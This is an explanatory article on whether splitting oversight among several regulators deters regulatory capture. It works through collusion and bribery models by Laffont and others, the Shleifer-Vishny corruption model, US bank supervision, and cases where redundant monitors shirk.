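# Splitting oversight among multiple regulators to deter capture

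## What regulatory capture is and the ways of dividing oversight

Governments set up regulators to make banks, power companies, drug makers and other firms follow rules they might otherwise ignore. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. One proposed defence is to divide oversight among several regulators, so that a firm that has won over one still has to deal with the rest. Economists, lawyers and political scientists disagree about whether this works. Dividing oversight can put more obstacles in a firm's way, but it can also let the firm choose the most lenient regulator.

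Accusations of capture are much more common than proof of it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reserve the word for regulation that an industry "consistently or repeatedly" turns away from the public interest through its own intent and action. A rule that happens to enrich established firms does not qualify. On their account, anyone alleging capture should define the public interest in terms that somebody could dispute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. As a cautionary example, they cite an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that enforced it would come to take "the business and railroad view of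 things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one man with an interest in the matter predicted it.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace the agency. They suspect that weak capture is fairly widespread, and a repair such as dividing oversight makes most sense for this kind.

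Most formal models of regulatory capture involve something close to a bribe, although capture does not require one. In these models, collusion is a side deal in which a regulator hides or softens a finding in return for money, a job or another favour. For example, an inspector might leave a cracked pressure vessel out of a report and take a job with the plant's owner a year later. The firm usually funds the deal from an information rent, the profit it keeps because the government does not know its true costs or conduct. A water company that can supply a unit for $6, while the government believes the cost is $8, keeps $2 on every unit. The economist Jean-Jacques Laffont connected collusion and information rents in *Multiregulation and Development* (2000), a survey of the reasons for having more than one regulator. A regulator who discovers the $6 cost can report it, which eliminates the rent,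 or keep quiet and take a share. The firm would therefore pay no more than the rent for the regulator's silence.

Two further terms describe what firms do when they can choose between authorities. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that it falls under the less demanding of the available rules or supervisors. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC, for example, gave up New York charters for national ones after a 2004 federal ruling widened national banks' exemption from state law, according to Econ Focus (2019), the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Forum shopping means choosing the authority expected to decide most favourably, as when a patent owner sues in the district whose juries tend to side with patent owners.

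### Ways of dividing the work

A government can divide oversight by task. Laffont gives the example of water in Great Britain, where price, quality and environmental regulation were separate jobs. Besides deterring capture, dividing tasks can give officials more reason to gather evidence, an argument Laffont takes from work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. Suppose the government can reward officials only according to the final decision. An official who has found good evidence for a project, and will be rewarded if it goes ahead, has no reason to look for evidence against it. If the government instead assigns one official to each side, both will keep looking for evidence.

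A government can divide oversight by time. For example, one agency approves a chemical plant's safety plan before the plant opens, and a court or a second agency judges the operator after a spill.

A government can also give two or more regulators authority over the same firm and conduct, which is called overlapping jurisdiction. In the United States, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all challenge a merger. Alternation is a variant in which regulators take turns, so the second examiner reviews what the first has already examined. Finally, the government can set up several regulators and let the firm choose one. Real systems mix these arrangements. For example, an American bank with a state charter has chosen its supervisors, who then take turns examining it.

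### Why the decision rule matters

Suppose that a firm has a 0.2 chance of capturing any given overseer, and that capturing one doesn't change its chance of capturing another. If the firm has to capture all of them, its chance of success is 0.2² with two overseers and 0.2³ with three. If it needs only one, it fails only when every overseer holds out, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.8² with two and 1 − 0.8³ with three.

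| Overseers | Firm must capture all | Firm needs only one | Captures perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.488 | 0.2 |

The same three agencies, each as honest as before, can therefore cut the risk to the public to one twenty-fifth of what it would be under a single agency, or more than double it, depending on what the firm needs from them. The risk falls if any one agency can investigate and punish the firm, because the firm must then capture all three. It rises if any one agency can issue the licence, because the firm then needs to capture only one.

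The other arrangements are harder to classify. A water company that wants to cheat on quality needs to capture only the quality regulator, so splitting tasks adds no protection of this sort unless the price regulator's work also turns up evidence about quality. When two examiners alternate, capturing one gives a firm some relief from scrutiny until the other arrives. A plant that has captured the agency approving its safety plan still faces the court after an accident.

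Laffont gives the formulas for two overseers as p² and p(2 − p), but uses them to describe honest mistakes. He took them from the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, who compared organizations in which two fallible officials must both approve a project with organizations in which either can. The drawback of requiring both is that more good projects are rejected. If each official wrongly turns down a good project one time in five, a good project gets through 64% of the time when both must agree and 96% of the time when one is enough. When the two officials make both kinds of mistake equally often, requiring both is better only if the expected loss from approving every bad project exceeds the expected gain from approving every good one, which may well be true for nuclear plants but is less obvious for restaurant permits.

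In the last column of the table, whatever captures one overseer also captures the others, so three overseers are worth exactly as much as one under either rule. A common superior, meaning one person or body that can direct, fund or dismiss several formally separate regulators, could cause this. So could a shared habit of leaving for jobs in the industry. Even a partial correlation can do damage. Suppose that one time in ten either all the overseers are captured or none are, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance of capturing all three is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 0.027, more than three times the figure in the table. Adding more overseers can never bring that chance below 0.02.

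Regulators might also make deals with each other. The arguments for separating them assume that they will not, and Laffont calls this assumption the arguments' major weakness, since regulators who colluded perfectly would act as a single regulator.

### Where the idea comes from

The political argument for dividing power is much older than the economic one. In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, a book of *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu (1748) argued that anyone with power tends to abuse it, and that "power should be a check to power". He also saw that separate bodies can fail to check each other when their members are too alike. Venice had one body to make laws, another to carry them out and a third to judge, but the magistrates in all three came from the same class of nobles, which in his view made them "almost one and the same power".

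Madison (1788) argued in *The Federalist 51* that to keep offices separate, the members of each department should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. Each officeholder also needs a personal motive to resist the others. He allowed an exception for judges, because their qualifications matter more than how they are chosen, and their permanent tenure would soon end any feeling of dependence on whoever appointed them. He wrote that dividing power between the states and the federal government, and then again within each, gave the people a "double security". Madison was concerned with government abusing its power over citizens, not with industries capturing agencies, but separate appointment and separate pay are still the obvious things to check when judging whether two regulators are independent.

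The political scientist Martin Landau used engineering to defend duplication in government, which public administrators of the time regarded as waste. His 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with an emergency landing he lived through, in which the rudder failed and the pilot used other features of the aircraft to land safely. Landau cites the mathematician John von Neumann's result that reliability increases geometrically as spare parts increase arithmetically, in a passage that Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) reprints. In a second passage, which appears in the same blog's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau argues that in an organization with the bare minimum of parts, "error could not be detected", because there is nothing to compare the result with.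 This second point may be more useful for thinking about capture, because when two agencies examine the same bank and only one finds trouble, someone has to explain the difference.

The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, quoted on fs.blog, used the example of car brakes. If one circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in a hundred. The analogy with regulators is limited because brake circuits fail by accident, whereas firms pursue capture deliberately. A firm can study its overseers, start with the weakest and use the first success to help with the second. The engineering case also doesn't support duplicating everything. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, wanted analysts to find the failures that could bring down a whole programme and add spare capacity there, just as a Boeing 747 carries three inertial navigation systems.

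Critics still object that overlapping oversight is wasteful. Doran (2011) notes in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* that more than a dozen US federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, and that most academic writers think governments should minimise such duplication. The argument that duplication improves reliability, he points out, relies on the duplicates having independent risks of failure. His own explanation is that overlapping committees in Congress, each protecting its jurisdiction, produce overlapping programmes by accident. If he is right, so much overlap is poor evidence that anyone thought it would prevent capture.

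In 1978 the economist Susan Rose-Ackerman extended the argument from error to bribery, suggesting that it may be worthwhile to increase the number of people an applicant must bribe to get a permit. Laffont, who later modeled the idea formally with David Martimort, credits it to her and Roger Congleton (1984).

### Who supervises American banks

Much of the evidence on divided oversight comes from US banking, which has nearly every arrangement described above. Labonte (2023), in *Who Regulates Whom?*, an overview for Congress, reports that oversight of the wider financial system is usually described as fragmented, with overlapping regulators and a dual structure of state and federal authorities. Which regulators oversee a bank depends mostly on its charter, the licence under which it operates.

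| Institution | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Bank with a national charter | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) |
| Bank with a state charter, member of the Federal Reserve System | State regulator and the Federal Reserve, generally in turn |
| Bank with a state charter, not a member | State regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), generally in turn |
| Parent company that owns a bank | Federal Reserve |

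Congress did not divide federal bank supervision to prevent capture. It created the OCC in 1863, mainly to help finance the Civil War, and the Federal Reserve in 1913, after a series of banking panics. The FDIC followed in 1933. According to the FDIC's own account, quoted in Econ Focus, the political compromise behind the agency apparently ruled out taking powers from any existing agency, so it became a third federal supervisor.

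A financially sound bank can change its supervisor by changing its charter. Fifth Third Bank switched from a state to a national charter in 2019 because it preferred one examiner to a state-by-state arrangement. After the financial crisis, most switches went the other way, with about 25 banks a year moving to state charters and two a year to national ones. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor at George Washington University, told Econ Focus that small banks find state regulators easier to reach. Since 2009, federal supervisors have refused to consider a switch while a serious enforcement action is pending.

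Supervisors have a financial stake in these moves. The OCC and most state regulators are funded by fees from the banks they supervise, so they lose revenue when a bank leaves. When a bank fails, however, the FDIC bears the cost through its insurance fund, which collects premiums from banks under both kinds of charter. This mismatch is one reason people fear competition in laxity, in which regulators relax their standards to attract or keep firms.

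Banks also have a stake in their supervision, because examiners give each bank a confidential CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise a bank's fees, bring examiners back more often and hold up its plans to expand. Ratings also let researchers compare the scores that two supervisors have each given the same bank, which is rare in the study of capture.

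### The three positions

The main argument for splitting oversight is that a firm has more officials to win over. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* also suggests that overlapping regulators may be less prone to blind spots and groupthink. Those who favor consolidation argue that a single regulator can look at a large financial group as a whole and can't blame another agency for failures, and that the firm can't switch to a more lenient regulator. A third position is that the better choice depends on the details. Laffont came close to this view when he judged the capture arguments for dividing regulators by function "ambiguous in the general case". The financial crisis did little to settle the matter, since Canada and the United Kingdom had both consolidated bank supervision, and Canada came through fairly well while Britain did not.

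## The model in which two regulators are cheaper to keep honest than one

Splitting oversight can protect the public even when every regulator would take a bribe. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows this with a model in which a government divides regulatory tasks, and the means of checking on a firm, among several self-interested regulators. The government pays regulators enough to make honesty worth more to them than any side deal, and it can cost less to pay two regulators who each know part of the truth than one who knows all of it.

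*Separation of Powers and Development* (Laffont and Meleu, 2001) presents a simpler version of the model that needs little more than school algebra. Laffont's survey includes their draft, with the full derivation, as an appendix.

### What silence is worth

The water company in the earlier example has a cost of either $6 or $8 a unit. The company knows its cost, but the government knows only the odds. The government buys the water with tax money and wants a supply in either case, so it has to offer terms that an $8 company would accept. Suppose it offers an $8 company $400 for 50 units. A $6 company could claim to be an $8 company, take the $400, spend $300 and keep $100. The government must therefore let a $6 company keep $100 to persuade it to admit its true cost. This $100 is the information rent, which equals the gap between the two costs multiplied by the output the government asks of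 a high-cost company.

The rent matters because it is funded by taxes, which discourage work and trade. Raising a dollar costs the public 1 + λ dollars, where λ (lambda) is the harm from that lost work and trade. If λ is 0.3, moving $100 from taxpayers to the company wastes $30.

To reduce the rent, the government looks for evidence from two sources. Let one be an engineering study of the pumps and the other an examination of the accounts. Each source either proves that the cost is $6 or turns up nothing. A regulator can hide proof but can't forge it, which rules out extortion by threatening an innocent company with false findings. For a company whose cost really is $6, there are four possible outcomes:

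| What the sources turn up | Probability | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from both | p₁₁ | 0.3 |
| Proof from the pumps only | p₁₂ | 0.2 |
| Proof from the accounts only | p₂₁ | 0.2 |
| Nothing | p₂₂ | 0.3 |

The company would pay up to its whole rent of $100 to have proof suppressed. The regulator gets less value than the company spends, because the parties have to hide the payment or disguise it as something else, such as a job that costs the company more than it is worth to the regulator. Laffont and Meleu write k for the fraction that reaches the regulator. It equals 1/(1 + μ), where μ (mu) is the transaction cost of the deal, so a high k means that collusion is easy. (One passage in the draft says the opposite, but the formulas are clear.) A bribe is worthless to the regulator at k = 0 and keeps its full value at k = 1. With k = 0.8, the company's $100 is worth $80 to the regulator.

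### The price of honesty

Suppose first that a single regulator sees both sources. The government must promise this regulator $80 for proof, or the company will outbid it. It pays whenever either source yields proof, so its expected payment for each $6 company is

(p₁₁ + p₁₂ + p₂₁) × k × rent = 0.7 × 0.8 × $100 = $56.

Now suppose an engineer oversees the pumps and an accountant oversees the accounts. An engineer who has found proof and is considering a bribe doesn't know what the accountant has found, but expects the accountant to report it honestly. Out of every 100 companies with a cost of $6, the engineer finds proof at 50, and at 30 of those the accountant has proof too. At those 30, the secret will come out whatever the engineer does, so the company has no rent to protect and will refuse to pay. The engineer's silence is worth $80 only at the other 20, so the chance of a bribe is worth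 an average of 20/50 × $80, or $32, to an engineer with proof.

The government has to match that amount and no more. Its rewards to the engineer must satisfy

p₁₁ × (reward if both report) + p₁₂ × (reward if only the engineer reports) ≥ p₁₂ × k × rent.

The accountant's condition is the same, with p₂₁ in place of p₁₂. Adding the two gives the expected payment with separate regulators:

(p₁₂ + p₂₁) × k × rent = 0.4 × 0.8 × $100 = $32.

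The $24 saving comes entirely from cases where both sources yield proof. Each regulator's honest report leaves the other with nothing to sell, and neither asks to be compensated for that effect. A single regulator who holds both proofs controls the whole secret and has to be offered the secret's full price.

A flat $32 for every report would satisfy the condition, but both regulators might then stay silent, each because the other does. They could share the bribe when both had proof, and the engineer would get $56 on average for hiding a finding, more than the $32 for reporting it. The government could instead pay $80 to a regulator who reports alone and nothing when both report. This costs the same on average, and it removes the temptation because a regulator who expected the other to stay silent could earn $80 by reporting.

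All this requires each regulator to decide whether to collude before learning what the other has found. If the engineer and the accountant can share their findings and coordinate their demands, neither will offer to collude with a company that the other is about to expose. The government must then pay each of them half the value of the bribe when both have proof.

| Outcome for a $6 company | Probability | Single regulator | Two separate regulators | Two who coordinate |
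|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof from both sources | 0.3 | $80 | $0 | $40 each |
| Proof from the pumps only | 0.2 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Proof from the accounts only | 0.2 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Nothing | 0.3 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Expected payment | | $56 | $32 | $56 |

So coordination eliminates the whole saving, even if the two regulators have different buildings, budgets and bosses. The saving comes from each regulator's uncertainty about what the other knows. The calculation also leaves out a briber who designs offers to exploit what each regulator expects of the other.

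Nobody in the model takes a bribe under either arrangement, because the government always pays enough to prevent it. The arrangements differ in how much that prevention costs, so a count of bribery cases couldn't test the model directly. Laffont and Meleu note that the model would need an addition to produce actual corruption, such as regulators who differ in how corruptible they are.

### What happens to output

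So far the company's output has stayed at 50 units. The government can also choose output, and it has a reason to ask a high-cost company for less than it otherwise would. Every unit it gives up there shrinks the rent a low-cost company can demand, and with it the bribe that company could afford. The best output is the one at which the public's value for the last unit from a high-cost company equals

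(1 + λ) × high cost + λ × ν/(1 − ν) × cost gap × w,

where ν (nu) is the probability that the company is a low-cost one. The weight w is the amount the government expects to pay out, to the company or to its regulators, for each dollar of rent at a low-cost company. When w is larger, output is lower.

| Arrangement | Formula for w | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1 | 1.00 |
| One corruptible regulator | p₂₂ + k(p₁₁ + p₁₂ + p₂₁) | 0.86 |
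| Two separate corruptible regulators | p₂₂ + k(p₁₂ + p₂₁) | 0.62 |
| Honest regulators, one or two | p₂₂ | 0.30 |

A single corruptible regulator is only a little better than none here, because the government gives the regulator most of what it takes from the company. Splitting oversight between two regulators closes about 40% of the gap between one corruptible regulator and honest regulation.

The government spends part of its saving on more water. Suppose the two cost levels are equally likely, λ is 0.3, and the public's value for another unit falls by 5 cents with each unit supplied. If the best output under one regulator is 50 units, it is about 52.9 under two. The rent rises from $100 to about $106, and the two regulators' expected rewards total about $34, instead of the $32 they would total if output stayed at 50. Consumers do better than before, as does a low-cost company that escapes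 detection. Regulators do worse, because expected rewards fall from $56 for one regulator to $34 shared between two. An existing regulator would probably fight the reform harder than the industry would.

Total costs can rise even when rewards fall. Laffont and Meleu count a regulator's reward as a benefit to the regulator, so society loses only the tax damage, which is 30 cents per dollar. With the numbers above and output at 50, half the companies are low-cost, so saving $24 on each of them is worth $3.60 per company overall. The second regulator's office and staff use up real resources, so each dollar spent on them costs society the full $1.30. A second regulator is therefore worth having only if it costs less than about $3 per company, against a possible rent of $100. If regulators' gains aren't counted as a benefit, the limit rises to $12. Either way, the case for separation is strongest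 where rents are very large compared with the cost of running an agency.

### Regulators who see the same things

Two regulators are no better than one if whatever corrupts one also corrupts the other. But if they tend to find the same evidence, each has more reason to fear that the other will report it.

To see the size of this effect, keep the chance that at least one source yields proof at 0.7 and change only the overlap.

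| Chance both have proof | Chance exactly one has proof | Single regulator | Two separate regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | $56 | $56 |
| 0.205 (independent findings) | 0.495 | $56 | $40 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | $56 | $32 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $56 | $16 |
| 0.7 | 0 | $56 | $0 |

Separation still saves money when the regulators' findings are independent. At the other extreme, their findings are identical, so a regulator with proof knows that the other has it too. The government promises $80 to any regulator who reports alone, but it never has to pay because both report. This case is also the most vulnerable to collusion, because neither regulator has to guess what the other knows. If they agree to stay silent together, the cost goes back to $56.

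Overlap is a drawback even when the regulators don't collude, because a source that only repeats what another has found uncovers no additional low-cost companies. New information is a separate reason to add a second source, and one honest regulator reading both sources would benefit from it as much as two would. *Separation of regulatory powers and development* (2005), a book chapter that returns to the argument, lists yardstick competition as a further reason for duplicating agencies. In yardstick competition, the government compares the agencies' correlated reports to remove any advantage they gain from knowing more than it does.

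The results in the table support giving real agencies overlapping jurisdictions rather than separate tasks, since regulators with different tasks rarely hold the same evidence.

### "Safe" offers

Dividing tasks can also help in Laffont and Martimort's original model, but this depends on how regulators ask for bribes. The result holds when regulators make safe offers, which the firm accepts whatever its characteristics.

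Suppose hiding an engineer's finding about the pumps is worth $100 to a company if its accounts also conceal something, and $40 if they don't. A regulator who knew about both the pumps and the accounts would ask for a bribe of $100 in the first case and $40 in the second. An engineer who knows only about the pumps has to ask for $40 to be sure the company will agree. The government can then pay the engineer less to stay honest, because the engineer's ignorance has reduced the bribe.

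Laffont and Martimort report that the result survives changes in the firm's preferences and in the order of moves, provided the offers are safe, meaning sure to be accepted. This restriction matters because an engineer who asks for $100 and risks refusal will get more on average than one who asks for $40 if the chance that the accounts conceal something is above 40%. Officials may still prefer the smaller bribe, since a company that refuses has leverage over the official who asked. But a bold official might risk asking for more, and the reward that deters a cautious one would then be too small.

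### Collusion between regulators, and weak institutions

Laffont considered collusion between regulators the main weakness of such arguments, but he saw a partial remedy. A government that controls what each regulator can observe can keep them unsure about each other, which makes it harder for them to collude. He also warned against having regulators supervise one another, because each can overlook the other's lapses in return for the same favour.

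Laffont and Meleu extend their model to include some chance that the two regulators collude and behave as one. With output fixed, the expected rewards in the example are $32 plus $24 times that chance, so a 50% chance would raise them to $44. Rewards never exceed those for a single regulator. In this version, separation does harm only when the remaining saving is less than the cost of the additional agency, or when specialised regulators are easier to bribe. Specialisation would have to make a large difference to matter in this example, since two separate regulators would cost $40 even if nothing were lost from bribes to specialists.

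The same formulas explain why separation is worth more, and is harder to achieve, where institutions are weak. Poor countries tend to have inefficient taxes, so each dollar of reward costs society more. Poor auditing makes bribes easier to pass, and governments know less about firms' costs, which leaves larger rents. All three increase the saving from separation. For example, if k doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the saving doubles from $12 to $24. Laffont and Meleu derive these effects for small values of each parameter and argue, less formally, that they hold more widely.

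Weaker investigation reduces the benefit of a second regulator, since the saving depends on both regulators finding proof. There are also practical difficulties: where collusion is easy, regulators are more likely to collude with each other, trained staff are scarce, and the taxes that pay for a second agency cost more to raise. The paper leaves the net effect ambiguous. Laffont advised starting with fairly centralised regulation of technical industries such as telecommunications, electricity and gas, spending aid money on training regulators, and dividing their powers later. He was willing to leave water management to local authorities from the start, because it takes a lot of local knowledge and little technical skill.

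### Monitors before and after an accident

Dividing oversight by time can make bribery harder in a different way, by limiting the occasions on which a firm can pay. In *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010), both monitors check whether the firm took proper care, one before any accident and the other afterwards.

The firm might be a chemical plant. Taking care costs it ψ (psi) and raises its chance of avoiding an accident from π₀ to π₁. The plant has no assets that the government could seize after an accident, so the government rewards it with an amount t if no accident happens. The reward could be money, or it could stand for lighter regulation in future or a better reputation. An inspector visits with probability p and, on each visit, has a chance ε (epsilon) of learning whether the plant took care. If it didn't, it forfeits the reward. The smallest reward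 that makes care worthwhile is

t = ψ / (π₁ − π₀ + π₀pε).

More inspection allows a smaller reward. A careless plant that hides its conduct may still get lucky and collect the reward t. That chance is worth π₀t, so the plant would pay an inspector up to that amount to protect it.

In Laffont and Meleu's model, every bribe loses the same fraction of its value. Here, a larger bribe loses a larger fraction, because it is harder to take out of the firm's accounts or more likely to attract attention. Suppose the plant's stake is $100, a bribe of $100 is worth $80 to the person who takes it, and a bribe of $125 is worth $93.75.

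If a single agency inspects the plant and investigates accidents, the plant can promise it $100 whatever happens. The agency will then keep quiet about what it finds if an accident leads to an investigation. The promise is worth $80 to the agency, so the government must offer $80 for an honest report.

If someone else investigates accidents, a successful investigation will expose the bribe as well as the carelessness, so the plant gains nothing by paying the bribe in that event. Suppose a careless plant avoids an accident 60% of the time, and half of all accidents lead to a successful investigation. There is then an 80% chance that the bribe is safe to pay. To spend the same $100 on average, the plant has to offer $125. The inspector values that offer at 0.8 × $93.75, or $75, so the government now needs to offer only $75.

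In general, if α is the chance that no investigation uncovers the truth and k(x) is what a bribe of x is worth to the recipient, the reward needed falls from k(π₀t) to αk(π₀t/α). If large bribes lost the same share of their value as small ones, these amounts would be equal and separation would achieve nothing. Hiriart and colleagues give sensible reasons for thinking that large bribes are harder to pass, but these fit cash better than jobs, because a firm can't easily split a job into smaller bribes paid in more states of the world.

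In the model, accident investigators can't punish the plant, because it has nothing left to take. The government would therefore never pay for an investigation if the monitors were honest or merged into one agency. It does pay when the monitors are separate, but only because investigations make it riskier to bribe inspectors before an accident. Real investigators also find out why accidents happen, which would justify their work even if no inspector ever took a bribe.

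In the basic version, the plant and the inspector assume the investigator will be honest. An extension lets the plant plan to bribe both. The investigator then needs a reward too, and separation is no longer always better. An approximation for small bribes implies that separation is better when the odds of the inspector learning the truth exceed the accident risk with care divided by the risk without it. If care reduces the risk from 40% to 10%, the inspector has to learn the truth more than 20% of the time. The model excludes deals between the inspector and the investigator, on the grounds that they would be too costly or too easily detected.

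Canadian aviation illustrates the idea. The Department of Transport long set safety standards, ran airports and air traffic control, licensed carriers and crews, and investigated crashes. Concern about its independence from the industry led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy did the opposite, combining its safety policy and safety oversight offices, a decision Hiriart and colleagues question. Neither case tests the model. A department that runs airports has reason to play down their part in a crash even if nobody bribes it, so the Canadian reform could have been wise for reasons unrelated to spreading payments.

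### Bank supervision

Boyer and Ponce (2012), in *Regulatory capture and banking supervision reform*, applied the argument to banks and concluded that splitting supervisory powers is better for society when bankers might capture supervisors. In an earlier working paper, *Central banks, regulatory capture and banking supervision reform* (2010), they argued that central banks have good reasons to conduct macroprudential supervision, which deals with risks to the whole financial system, but that another body should conduct microprudential supervision, which deals with the soundness of each bank.

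Boyer (2013), in *Supervision architecture and regulatory capture*, a presentation at the European Central Bank, models a bank whose riskiness has two parts, each either high or low. Supervisors may find evidence about each part. A single supervisor with two findings can hide one or both, so the government has to make each of these options unattractive. With two supervisors, each has at most one finding to hide and doesn't know what the other holds. By the same logic as safe offers, the government then has only one condition to meet, which it can set by the smallest amount the bank might gain from silence.

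The bribed supervisor in this model hides good news. Supervisors find evidence only when a part of the bank's risk is low, and a safe bank profits by passing for a risky one, just as the $6 water company profits by passing for an $8 one. People who worry about capture usually fear that bank supervisors will hide bad news, such as loans that will never be repaid. The same reasoning may apply to bad news, but Boyer's formulas don't cover that case.

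The gain from a second supervisor may also be small. Boyer finds only that it is "at least equal to zero", and his welfare measure omits the cost of running another agency. Having two supervisors makes regulation less distorted for banks of middling risk but more distorted for others. He raises the possibility of separate units inside a central bank if duplication costs too much, but both units would then answer to the same governor.

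A column on VoxEU, an economics website, recommended the split to European governments. It noted that better rules on supervisors' independence and accountability had not spared countries from the financial crisis, since 11 of the 15 countries that ranked highest on such rules suffered severely. The column acknowledged that banks would have to report to two agencies and that the agencies would have to coordinate, but said the models show that the benefits exceed these costs. Boyer's model leaves those costs out, so it can't show this. In Laffont and Meleu's version, whether the benefits exceed the costs depends on how much the second regulator costs.

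Some evidence suggests that shared supervision does more good where capture is more likely. Fraccaroli (2020) compared 116 countries between 1970 and 2016, measuring trouble at banks by the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying properly. That share was lower where a central bank and another agency both supervised individual banks than where only one of them did. The difference was statistically significant only in countries that scored badly on an index of corruption, which Fraccaroli used to measure the risk of capture.

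The theory predicts this correlation, but the causation could run the other way, since troubled banks might lead a government to change its supervisors. Fraccaroli thinks this is a limited problem because countries have rarely changed their arrangements. That also makes it hard to observe the effect of a change, and his regressions already remove whatever is constant about each country. He excluded the United States as a special case. He counted supervision as shared only when two bodies did the same job, so his result supports overlapping jurisdiction more directly than the division between macroprudential and microprudential work that Boyer and Ponce proposed.

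## Models in which adding regulators weakens oversight

Laffont and Martimort's case for separate regulators relies on assumptions that make the government's task fairly easy. The government sets the regulators' rewards, the regulators receive evidence without effort, the firm can't choose who oversees it, and nobody makes an honest mistake. Economists and lawyers who drop any one of these assumptions find cases in which a second regulator makes oversight worse.

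### Officials who each charge their own bribe

*Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) studies officials who sell permits for private gain. Suppose 100 people want to open a shop, and opening is worth $1 to one of them, $2 to the next and so on up to $100. If the bribes total $30, about 70 of them will pay. An official who controls every permit earns the most by charging $50. Fifty shops open, and the official collects $2,500.

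If each shop instead needs a fire certificate from one official and a trading licence from another, and the two set their bribes separately, both will charge too much. An official who adds a dollar to the price drives away a shopkeeper who would have paid them both, but loses only one of the two bribes. If one charges x, the other does best by charging (100 − x)/2, so each ends up charging $33.33. Only 33 shops open, and the two officials together make less than one did alone.

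| Officials each shop must pay | Bribe to each | Total per shop | Shops that open | Officials' combined takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $33.33 | $66.67 | 33 | $2,222 |
| 3 | $25 | $75 | 25 | $1,875 |
| 9 | $10 | $90 | 10 | $900 |

Shleifer and Vishny blamed repeated demands for bribes on weak governments that do not control their own agencies. In their example, a foreigner investing in a Russian company after the fall of communism had to bribe a series of ministries and local bodies. They suggested letting several officials issue the same permit, so that an applicant asked for a bribe could go to another official. Competition would then push the bribe towards zero.

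Required approvals can multiply even without bribery. In *An Economic Analysis of Regulatory Overlap and Regulatory Competition*, Li studied China's regulation of inbound foreign investment and found that agencies competing for authority chose to add hurdles for investors instead of giving them a choice between agencies. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues found that contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships faced higher compliance costs where there was more bureaucratic redundancy, though the relationship was not linear.

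Capture, though, usually involves selling immunity from a rule, so fewer sales are a better outcome. Say that 100 factories would each pay for immunity up to what the required safety equipment would cost them. If each factory has to pay off two inspectors, 33 buy immunity, compared with 50 under a single inspector, and the 17 that make up the difference install the equipment. If either inspector can grant immunity alone, competition drives the price towards zero and nearly every factory buys it. Shleifer and Vishny's remedy for lawful permits, competition between officials, is therefore about the worst possible arrangement for enforcing a safety rule.

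A count of bribes would not show the improvement, because about 33 factories paying two inspectors make about 67 payments in total, more than the 50 that a single inspector collects. The improvement depends on law-abiding factories not having to pay bribes. If inspectors can invent violations, honest owners have to pay too, and a second inspector raises the cost of staying in business.

Laffont thought it misleading to conclude from Shleifer and Vishny that centralized regulation is less corrupt, because the argument leaves out that a government dividing the work can also change what it pays for honest reports. Officials in both models ignore how their choices affect each other. This raises bribes in Shleifer and Vishny's model, while in Laffont and Martimort's it reduces what the government must pay for honest reports. But Laffont's reply requires a government that can promise rewards and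 keep paying them, and Shleifer and Vishny were writing about governments that had lost control of their ministries.

### Inspectors who leave the work to each other

Finding evidence usually takes effort. Suppose an inspection costs an agency 3 in staff time and catches a violation half the time, and a catch by any agency is worth 10 to every agency. An agency working alone inspects, because the expected benefit of 5 exceeds the cost. A second agency's inspection matters only if the first missed the violation, so its expected benefit to the second agency is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10, or 2.5. This is less than the cost, so the second agency does not inspect, and the public pays for two agencies when only one is inspecting. Both agencies would be better off if they could agree to a second inspection and split its cost, since it is worth 5 to the pair and costs 3.

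If the agencies can't tell what the others are doing, each may inspect only some of the time. In equilibrium, the expected benefit of an inspection equals its cost, which in this example happens when there is a 60% chance that all the other agencies miss the violation.

| Agencies | Chance that each inspects | Chance that someone catches the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% |
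| 3 | 45% | 54% |
| 4 | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 11% | 43% |

In this model, two or three agencies do better than one, but four do slightly worse than one. As the government adds more, the chance of detection keeps falling towards 40%.

Effort is rarely all or nothing. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) lets each monitor choose how thorough to be and punishes all of them equally if an error gets past everyone. Each monitor then makes a little less effort when another joins. The team as a whole becomes more reliable only if what Cheng calls the elasticity of marginal monitoring cost exceeds 1, meaning that each halving of a monitor's miss rate costs more than the one before. If every halving costs the same, the reduced effort exactly cancels the benefit of adding monitors. If each halving costs less than the one before, adding monitors makes the team less reliable. That could happen where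 most of the expense lies in learning a bank's systems.

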